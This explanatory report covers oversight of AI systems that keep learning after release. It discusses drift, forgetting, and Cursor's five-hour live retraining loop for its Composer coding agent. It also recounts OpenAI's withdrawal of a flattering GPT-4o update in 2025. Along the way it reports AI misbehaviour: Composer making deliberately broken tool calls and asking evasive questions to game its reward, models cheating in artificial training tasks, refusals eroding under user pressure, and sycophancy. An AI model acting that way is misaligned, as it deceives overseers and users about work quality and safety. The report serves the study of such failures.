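# Overseeing AI systems that keep learning after deployment

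## How an AI system can go on learning after release

In continual learning, an AI system already in use changes its behaviour lastingly in response to what it encounters, without its developer releasing a new version. People learn this way all the time. A new employee, for example, usually stops making a mistake after a manager has corrected it twice. Most AI systems on the market learn this way only to a limited extent, and the methods for checking their safety were developed for systems with that limit. Testers examine a system before release, and everyone who relies on their findings assumes that the public is using the same system the testers examined.

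### Train, freeze, test, release

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a large web of connected simple units. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the model responds. During training, the developer adjusts the weights, first using enormous amounts of text and then using examples and ratings that make the model helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. When training ends, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, tests it and puts it into service. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed in use and which keeps no information from one session to the next.

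Users cannot teach a frozen model anything that lasts. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as the news outlet Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* in January 2026. For now, this protects the model. If every reaction changed it, malicious users could make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably undo its original training over time.

Developers improve their models in batches. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, explains why the pause between training and use matters so much. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, its report stays valid until the next version comes out, because the model doesn't change before then.

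The post then describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known security holes. Over the next six months, it works with security researchers, who discuss such holes for good reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them. Many users also object to its refusals, and because most of them turn out to be legitimate, it learns to give way. Nobody has attacked CodeBot, but the test report from before its release no longer describes the model in use.

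Change of this kind, measured against a tested version, is called drift, and the path a system follows as it learns is called its trajectory. Oxford Martin AIGI warns that if a system is tested continuously to limit drift, the tests become part of the experience it learns from, and it may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. Continual learning is also a problem for methods of shaping a model's values. Many of them assume a single base model that does not change, according to the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

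### Three levels of learning

How much of this applies to a product depends on where it stores what it learns. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels.

| Where the learning happens | What changes | How long it lasts | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | The text the model has in view | Until the session ends | A user asks a chatbot for short answers and gets them for the rest of the chat |
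| Through a memory store | Files or records kept outside the model | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes them | An assistant notes that a company writes in German, and opens in German next week |
| Through changed weights | The model itself | Across sessions, until further training or a return to an older checkpoint | An autocomplete tool gets better at guessing edits because programmers accept some guesses and reject others |

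Learning within a session is continual only in a loose sense, since nothing learned is kept after the chat ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues include it because it already breaks the assumption that the same question always gets the same treatment. They write z(s,t) for the system's internal state after turn t of session s, which includes its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x), and after each turn the state changes according to the input, the output and any feedback. In a strictly frozen system the state stays at its starting value, z(0,0), so the distribution of answers depends only on x and is the same for every user on every day. If the state can change, two people who ask the same question may be dealing with systems that behave differently.

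A product can combine these levels, for example by keeping a memory store and also changing its weights. It can do either separately for each user or centrally for everybody. If it learns separately for each user, the copies diverge, and there are too many for any tester to examine one by one. Central learning leaves only one system to examine, but anything bad it learns reaches every user.

### Catastrophic forgetting

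Changing the weights while the system is in use is the hardest of these to do well. A neural network's knowledge is spread over the same weights, so training on something new overwrites part of what was there. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models suffer from it more. The human brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex adjusts slowly.

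The same difficulty arises in factories. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of data from Bosch, where a model that predicts machine maintenance has to learn 25 product configurations as they are introduced, without getting worse at the earlier ones still in production. Retraining on all the data was often impractical because the machines produce too much to store. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on the new data. This is a real gain, but on a narrow prediction task that is very different from what a general assistant does.

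Developers can partly prevent language models from forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small added layer, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Google researchers have redesigned the network itself so that some parts change quickly and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Samuel Knoche, 2026) describes one of their tests, in which a model had to learn two little-spoken languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model forgot Manchu when it learned Kalamang, while a version with three speeds of learning retained nearly all of it. The researchers built that version on an existing model with 8 billion weights, and the largest model they trained from scratch on the full new design had 1.3 billion. Both are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on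 continual learning, told Transformer that this line of work was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and has co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, sounds less sure. He said in September 2026 that common methods of updating a model begin to erase its general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, changes the weights much less, so it preserves more but also adds little new knowledge. The journalist 张 reported these remarks in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI means AI improving itself).

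Forgetting is also a safety problem, because a model can lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests just as it can lose its French. That tendency is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of programming, and Oxford Martin AIGI points out that no barrier separates them.

### Legible and bounded updates

An update is any lasting change that learning makes, whether to weights or to a memory store. The danger of updates depends largely on two properties that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* puts first. This is the third post in a 2026 sequence on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk.

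A legible update is one that people can read and edit, such as a note in plain language. If an assistant has written down a harmful lesson, someone can find the line and delete it. Removing a lesson stored in the weights means altering millions of numbers without breaking anything else, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Legibility also helps earlier in the process, because people can filter updates by checking what the system kept instead of guessing from what it was shown.

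A bounded update keeps the system within a set distance of the tested version. Without a limit, many small, harmless-looking changes can add up to a system that the original tests don't cover. The limit preserves some of the value of the old test results, and lets overseers know roughly how bad things could get before the system needs testing again.

Both properties come in degrees, and they do not correspond exactly to the split between notes and weights. Researchers may learn to interpret some changes to weights, and a model rewarded for short, useful notes may start writing them in a dense private shorthand that people cannot read. Text is also easy to copy. If a system's whole acquired character is stored in a few files, anyone who has them, including another AI system, could duplicate the system. The LessWrong writers, who prefer text, acknowledge this risk but still consider opaque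 shared memory the greater worry.

### How values might change in use

The LessWrong sequence focuses more on changes in a system's goals than on lost skills and weakened refusals, which are fairly easy to picture. It describes three ways the goals could change.

**Training on tasks nobody selected for safety.** Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad habits. A system that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. Jobs can affect people in the same way. Lawyers paid by the hour may become less honest about their time, and sales staff may get better at manipulation. In an early example with AI, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI authorship. The effects of such training are hard to predict because training on one narrow kind of misconduct sometimes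 produces misconduct in unrelated areas, which is known as emergent misalignment.

**Reflection on its own goals.** The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for what happens when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, as when a person starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up a utilitarian. The result may be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a wish to end suffering by ending life. Several things could trigger this process in an AI system. Its goals may conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do, and it may settle the conflict by ranking one above the other. Its developer may ask it to reflect, as Anthropic does in the document that describes the values it wants Claude to have. Or the system may change its mind about what exists. For example, if it cares about conscious beings but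 comes to believe that consciousness doesn't exist, it has to decide what to care about instead. Current chatbots can also reason this way, but they lose the conclusion when the chat ends, while a system with lasting memory can keep it.

**Spread between copies.** Thousands of copies of a model may work at once, and having each learn alone would be wasteful, so developers have a reason to let them share a memory store or even changes to weights. A goal that one copy acquires could then spread to the rest. The post relies here on Alex Mallen's argument that the goals most likely to spread are the bad ones, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a motive to shape its successors, unlike a copy with modest aims. As a weak precedent, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post texts online that bring up the same persona in other people's chats.

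These three ways of learning can build on each other. For example, one copy of the system could pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a principle when it reflects, and pass it on to other copies through shared memory.

This is mostly argument by analogy, and the LessWrong writers raise many objections themselves. They acknowledge that other researchers disagree with them about reflection. An agent can ask how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers may succeed in building systems that do not question their instructions. The writers reply that working out how to do something often means asking whether an intermediate step is worth doing, so the habit of questioning goals will exist, though they grant that it is less obvious whether it extends to the highest goals. They are cautiously optimistic about character training, in which developers deliberately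 instil a stable set of dispositions, and suggest that a learning model could get a little of it each day. They also think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a system whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable, particularly if readable updates prove good enough for most office work.

That last reassurance is weaker than it looks, because the same writers expect developers of openly downloadable models to release unbounded learners anyway once the technique is common. If those learners are much more capable, commercial rivals will be tempted to follow. Companies may also use such systems internally on research problems well before outsiders see them.

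Continual learning could also make some kinds of oversight easier. Readable memories let a monitor see what a system has come to know and believe, as well as what it is doing. Correction could also be faster. When a system misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could retrain it on that situation at once, whereas the usual fix today is to add a line to its standing instructions. But nobody yet knows whether a method that works well for teaching skills also works for teaching values. An honest system with a good record of its past actions could also explain them better.

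### Sutskever's eager student

Some developers want AI systems to become competent mainly by learning on the job. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described such a system in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the idea of a finished general intelligence misled the field. In his view, people are not general in that sense either, because they have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning the rest. He imagines releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" and sending it off to become a programmer or a doctor. Release would include a period of trial and error. Patel suggested that the system would then join an organisation much as a human worker does, and Sutskever agreed.

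Patel also pointed out that the comparison with a human worker breaks down because human workers cannot merge their minds. If copies of one model learn every job in the economy and then pool what they have learned, the result could be superintelligent in practice even if nobody improves the underlying program. Sutskever did not dispute this. He expected rapid economic growth and said that gradual release would be part of any plan, and that he had come to consider it more important over the past year. He also said it would help if the power of the strongest systems could be capped, though he did not know how.

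An AI system released as an eager student, to learn a job such as medicine after deployment, is hard to test. A test on the day of release could measure how fast it learns and what its dispositions are, but not its competence as a doctor, which it would not yet have.

### Notes or weights?

Sutskever's student needs a way to keep what it learns, and researchers disagree about whether notes in memory files are enough. Much of the oversight problem depends on the answer, because if notes are enough, what the system learns can stay in a form people can read.

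In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the pseudonymous writer HunterJay (2026) argues that written notes are enough for a model to go on learning. After each task the model writes a few short memories, which stay in view, and longer documentation, which it can look up. Suppose the model can hold a million tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word) and needs half of that for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, it can run for 50 days before the space fills up. By then a new model is out, which inherits the notes and compresses them. HunterJay says the figures are invented to show how much room there is. On this view, people need to change their brains to learn because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, and a machine that can keep a million may not need to. When notes work badly today, it is because writing them is difficult.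 The model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know, which developers can train it to do.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI similarly wrote that simply scaling up current systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Commenters on HunterJay's post argued forcefully that notes can hold facts but not skill. A model can read the rules of chess and play a passable game, they said, but neither a model nor a person can become a world-class player by reading. HunterJay replied that a model could write down the reasons for its mistakes and play better next time. That is true, but a commenter answered that looking things up with existing skills is still different from acquiring a deep new one.

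Patel agrees with the commenters. In June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compared learning through notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and then write advice for the next student, who has never touched one. He also argued that keeping everything in the context window does not scale, whereas compressing it into the weights does. In Llama 3 70B, each token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes of memory, while the weights store only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less. Patel thinks this compression is also what turns experience into general understanding. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) also concludes that learning has to move into the weights, and adds that the cost of doing this rises with the generality of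 the model.

The main obstacle for Patel's side of the argument is that a model learns slowly from few examples when it learns through weight updates. A week in one office is enough for a person to learn from, but ordinary training needs far more data. One possible solution is to train the model to make the same predictions without the week's record in view as it makes with the record in view. Patel considers this promising but has no proof that it will work at scale.

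The two camps' views overlap. HunterJay expects weight-based learning to arrive eventually and claims only that most of the practical benefit can come before it does. The LessWrong writers think readable notes may be enough for most office jobs, but that the hardest research needs changes to weights. If they are right, learning will be hardest to inspect in the systems that do the most consequential work.

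### Which systems learn from use today

By late 2026, all chatbots could learn within a session, and memory stores were common. ChatGPT and Claude both keep notes on their users between chats, and programmers routinely give coding agents a file of standing instructions that the agents can add to. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe both kinds of learning as widely used, and changes to a model's weights after release as a subject of research.

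Some narrow products are exceptions. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has an autocomplete model that learns from which suggested edits users accept. By Patel's count, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor also revises its larger coding model, Composer, in a five-hour cycle. The autocomplete model pools what it learns from all users. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no product that learned different things in its weights for different users.

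The available evidence suggests that no leading laboratory changes the weights of its main public models directly from live use. Knoche wrote early in 2026 that no frontier model could learn that way. In June Patel complained that the laboratories spend 30 to 50 percent of their computing power on serving users and learn almost nothing from it. In September Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, spoke of continual learning in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) as something that might never be solved. On 24 November Patel still argued, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

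These are the views of well-informed outsiders, not statements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about their own practice, and they would not reveal an experiment running inside one of those companies. Insiders have predicted otherwise. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, for example, forecast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

Frequent releases may become hard to distinguish from continual learning before anyone announces a breakthrough. 张 reports that Millidge, O'Neill and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, expect the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. HunterJay similarly argues that a model that passes its notes to an improved successor every hour is, for practical purposes, learning continually. Each hourly version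 would stay fixed while people used it, but it would be replaced long before a safety test that takes weeks could finish.

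## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users' reactions

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is a real counterpart to the hypothetical CodeBot. Given a request such as fixing a bug, it works through many steps, reading files, running commands and changing code. Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions to its work, much as it trains its smaller autocomplete model on accepted and rejected edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the retraining works, and describe two ways it went wrong, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), which Cursor published on 26 March 2026.

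Cursor had first tried the method on Tab, its autocomplete model. Tab's suggestions are easy to score, because the programmer either presses a key to accept each one or keeps typing. Cursor trained Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was high enough, with a new round of training every 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the version released in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Composer's work is harder to score, because a session may run to 50 steps and no single keypress shows whether the user is satisfied.

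### The five-hour loop

Before Composer meets any users, Cursor trains it on simulated coding sessions. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but a simulated person can't, and the person decides what to ask for and whether the answer will do. Cursor therefore adds a further stage of training on real sessions, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a loop:

1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.
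2. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with that checkpoint.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards, numbers that mark what the model did as good or bad.
4. From the rewards, Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and changes them.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to see whether anything has become much worse.
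6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes into service and the loop starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions of Composer in a day. Everyone who uses Composer through Auto contributes to the same learning, all of which is stored in the model's weights. Composer 2, released in March 2026, has about a trillion weights.

Cursor trains Composer to please its users but has said little about how it scores their reactions. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about something the model produced. He declined to answer when asked about the reward signal used in Composer's training. Jackson and colleagues reveal only that part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.

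### Why the data must be fresh

Training data is on-policy when it comes from the version of the model being trained. Suppose users complain that Monday's checkpoint writes too many code comments. Training on those complaints reduces the comments, and Tuesday's checkpoint writes about the right number. If Cursor kept training on Monday's complaints, it would push the model towards writing too few. One reason Jackson and colleagues give for the short cycle is that old data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

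Stale data would also complicate a process that is already noisy. In a simulation, Cursor can set the model the same task many times and compare the attempts, typically 16 or 128 of them, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies infrastructure for the training. A real user gives the model one try, so it is hard to tell a poor decision from a difficult task, and the loop needs very large batches of data. Mistakes also do more harm when they waste a programmer's time instead of computing time. Cassano says a model has to be good already before live training can improve it, both for that reason and because people who dislike a model stop using it and leave no feedback.

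The need for fresh data conflicts with the need for long safety tests. While testers examine a new checkpoint, users are still reacting to the old one. If the tests took a week, Cursor would have to pause training for a week or train the new checkpoint on reactions to its predecessor. Cassano said his team was trying to shorten the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it as Composer took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect the same change. Most users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour, but someone who leaves an agent working in the background may not look at the result for several hours. There will be fewer reactions, but each will concern a finished piece of work.

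### What the loop improved

Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a product. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent. Follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 percent, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3 percent.

These improvements are modest, but they come from real work, which is a point in their favor. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many people took part, how long the tests ran or how large the margins of error were. They also do not separate the effects, and people may complain less simply because the answers arrive faster. None of the three measures shows directly whether the code was correct or secure. An edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has looked at it closely, and complaints can fall because dissatisfied users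 have switched to another model.

### Broken tool calls and evasive questions

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For example, a model that is penalized for complicated code may learn to split the code into absurdly small functions. Jackson and colleagues consider the risk greater in live training because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere from Cursor's data collection to the reward formula. Composer found at least two such flaws.

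One exploit involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to make other software do something, such as open a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like useless data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

The model learned to make broken calls even though those examples were left out of its training, probably because honest attempts at hard tasks often failed and training made them less likely each time. The probabilities of everything the model might do next have to add up to one, so anything training didn't penalize became more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how anyone noticed the problem.

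The other flaw was that Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid edits that looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask what the user means when a request is ambiguous, rather than rush into changing code. But part of the reward depended on edits, and Composer learned that it would not be penalized for code it did not write.

A sensible reward function would discourage asking questions instead of editing beyond a certain point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. If the chance of a good edit is p, the expected reward for editing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Asking then has the higher expected reward only when p is below one half, so a capable model goes on editing most of the time. In Cursor's reward function, however, a quirk that Jackson and colleagues do not explain meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. They say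 the model's rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the percentage of responses containing edits, and changed the reward function until the behaviour was stable.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Despite these cases, Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object when the model cheats, and their objections are in effect bug reports.

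Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of the next version, gives some support for this. It describes cheats that were possible only because the training tasks were artificial. Cursor had deleted features from working programs and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct outside software. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted answer for the model to find. Cassano also says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and then try tricks that work there. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and the real one.

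But as Jackson and colleagues say themselves, the argument assumes that the reward truly captures what users want. When it doesn't, reward hacking happens. Users' reactions did not correct the model's evasive questions. Cursor's staff had to spot a falling edit rate and change the formula. They could do that because they were already tracking edits, and a cheat that didn't affect any metric they tracked could have lasted much longer. The broken tool calls are worse for the argument, because Cursor was discarding the examples that would have exposed them.

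Newer models may need less policing of this kind. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that keeps training after release can learn to cheat again whenever its reward has a loophole.

### Harms that users miss or reward

Users can only penalise problems they notice, and in this loop they mostly react within an hour. A security hole may sit in a program for months before anyone exploits it. A change may work on the programmer's machine and fail when thousands of customers use it. By then, the checkpoint that wrote the code has long been replaced, and the user's original reaction, probably a favourable one, has already shaped later checkpoints. Cursor sells tools for such problems. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* introduced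 two in September 2026. One looks for security flaws in a codebase, and the other monitors a change after it goes live and intervenes if something breaks.

Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. When a badly written app leaks its customers' data, those customers never rate the model that wrote it. Training on user data can also expose the users themselves. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* covers a possible leak of this kind, in work on a different product, a personal agent called Grok Bot. Such a leak would not show up in anyone's reaction to an edit.

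Harms that users like are more troubling, because retraining on user reactions would reinforce them. If Cursor scores every complaint about a refusal as a failure, Composer could lose its caution, as CodeBot did. A user in a hurry may also be pleased when an agent gets a failing test to pass by weakening the test. People also like agreement, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter users. Jackson and colleagues report none of these effects in Composer, but their three published measures would not reveal them, and some of the effects would make the figures look better.

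### What the release gate checks

Jackson and colleagues describe only one check on a new checkpoint before it reaches the public, which is the set of tests at the end of each cycle. They name one suite, CursorBench, and say that Cursor looks for significant drops in performance. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench consists of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, and the solutions are long, with a median of 181 changed lines. Cursor scores whether the program works, the quality of the code, and the agent's efficiency and conduct.

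Other suites test whether the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, follows instructions, leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question, and writes clear code and comments. These suites are a serious attempt to measure whether an agent is good to work with. The test of ambiguous requests might also help catch a model that asks too many questions.

The main text of the report describes no test of whether Composer refuses to write malware, how much it could help an attacker, or whether it behaves well when its situation suggests that nobody is watching. Jackson and colleagues mention none either. Cursor may run such tests without publishing them. The report does mention refusals in a public benchmark, where OpenAI's safety filters blocked a few tasks and Cursor scored each one as zero. That is a reasonable way to compare coding ability, but a gate based only on such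 scores would favour a model that never refuses.

The gate has other weaknesses. According to AI Engineer, the practical test for the first Composer was whether Cursor's developers would choose a checkpoint for their daily work. Developers can't try a checkpoint for a week if it is due to be replaced in five hours, so Cursor has to rely on automated test suites instead. These suites use the same software as customers but run in simulated environments, so Cassano's remark about models that recognise a fake environment applies to them too.

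Benchmarks can also leak into training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* said CursorBench avoided this problem because its tasks came from private sessions. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the training data for a new model had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left out the score, removed the data for future models and began a larger revision of the benchmark.

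A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the one before can also miss slow decline. At one release every five hours, Composer could go through 144 versions in 30 days. If each version lost a tenth of a point on some measure, too little to distinguish from chance, the total loss would be more than 14 points. Cursor would probably notice a fall that large in coding ability, since it publishes CursorBench scores for its main versions, but it would not notice a decline in something it never measured. In simulated training, Cursor discourages large shifts in behaviour with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Jackson and colleagues mention no such penalty in the live loop and no fixed limit on how far Composer may move from a tested version, so by their account its updates are neither legible nor bounded.

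### Changes since March 2026

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a more precise way to correct mistakes. A single reward at the end of a long session makes it hard to tell which of several hundred steps went wrong. Cursor now inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities for its next step. It then trains the model to have those probabilities without the hint. The company also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. This led the model to find ways to cheat, which Cursor caught by using AI agents to monitor the training. These improvements apply to simulated training, and the announcement does not mention the live loop.

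Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, jointly trained Grok 4.5 using trillions of tokens of data on how Cursor's users work with code and agents. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build in early December. Composer 2.5 was still in service in November, according to outages.live's *Cursor* (2026). Neither the Composer 2.5 nor the Grok 4.5 announcement says whether Cursor still updates a model every five hours. In March, Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, each of which would need its own tests.

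### Similar loops elsewhere

There is little public evidence that other companies do the same with a large model. When Cursor described the Tab loop, it called its approach unusual and said most other providers trained models using fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new one every few months. Dzhulgakov says Fireworks helps many customers with reinforcement learning and urges them to train against their own products. But he mostly means connecting the model to a company's real software during training, which doesn't require live users.

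The method is easy enough to copy on a small scale. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) documents an open-source version modelled on Tab, which it calls the first successful use of such learning in a live product. The system collects acceptances and rejections, updates the model at once, and then runs an A/B test comparing the new model's acceptance rate with the old one's before full release. The model was also trained on acceptance, so one that had learned to win approval for bad code would pass.

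## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025, and how rollback works

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to a version that had learned to win approval and had passed an A/B test. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. On 29 April, the company published a short account of what had gone wrong, followed by a longer one on 2 May. Later that year, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation that covered the same events.

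OpenAI trained the new version of GPT-4o before releasing it, and the model did not learn from users while they talked to it, so the case shows the problem in its simplest form. OpenAI also knew which release had caused the trouble and still had the previous version.

### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

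The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged people to act on impulse.

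Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

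### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, using fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day |
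| Expert testers | How the model felt to people who knew its intended character | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against sycophancy. Its measures included thumbs ratings, and the new reward came from the same kind of ratings, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on the test.

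The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. They also cite three employees who said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI chose good metrics over the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

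OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the withdrawn update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

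These changes are sensible for a company that releases a few major updates a year. GPT-4o received five in its first year. A company that updated its model every five hours would not have time for most of these changes, so it would depend more on being able to undo its mistakes.

### Rollback for a system that learns constantly

Microsoft met an early version of this problem with Tay, an experimental chatbot launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (International Business Times, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Hostile users soon got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised by 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft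 could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft could switch off an experiment, but a company whose customers depend on its product needs to restore an earlier saved state and keep the product running. Restoring that state is called rollback, and for a model that learns constantly, it requires saving more than the weights.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights | They determine how the model responds |
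| Optimiser state | The optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages from recent updates, which affect the next ones |
| Memory store | A restored model that reads the faulty version's notes may repeat its mistakes |
| Prompts | The same weights can behave differently under different standing instructions |
| Reward rules | If a flawed rule stays in force, the restored model will probably learn the same fault again |
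| Data log | Without a record of what the model learned from, and in what order, nobody can repeat the training without the bad examples |

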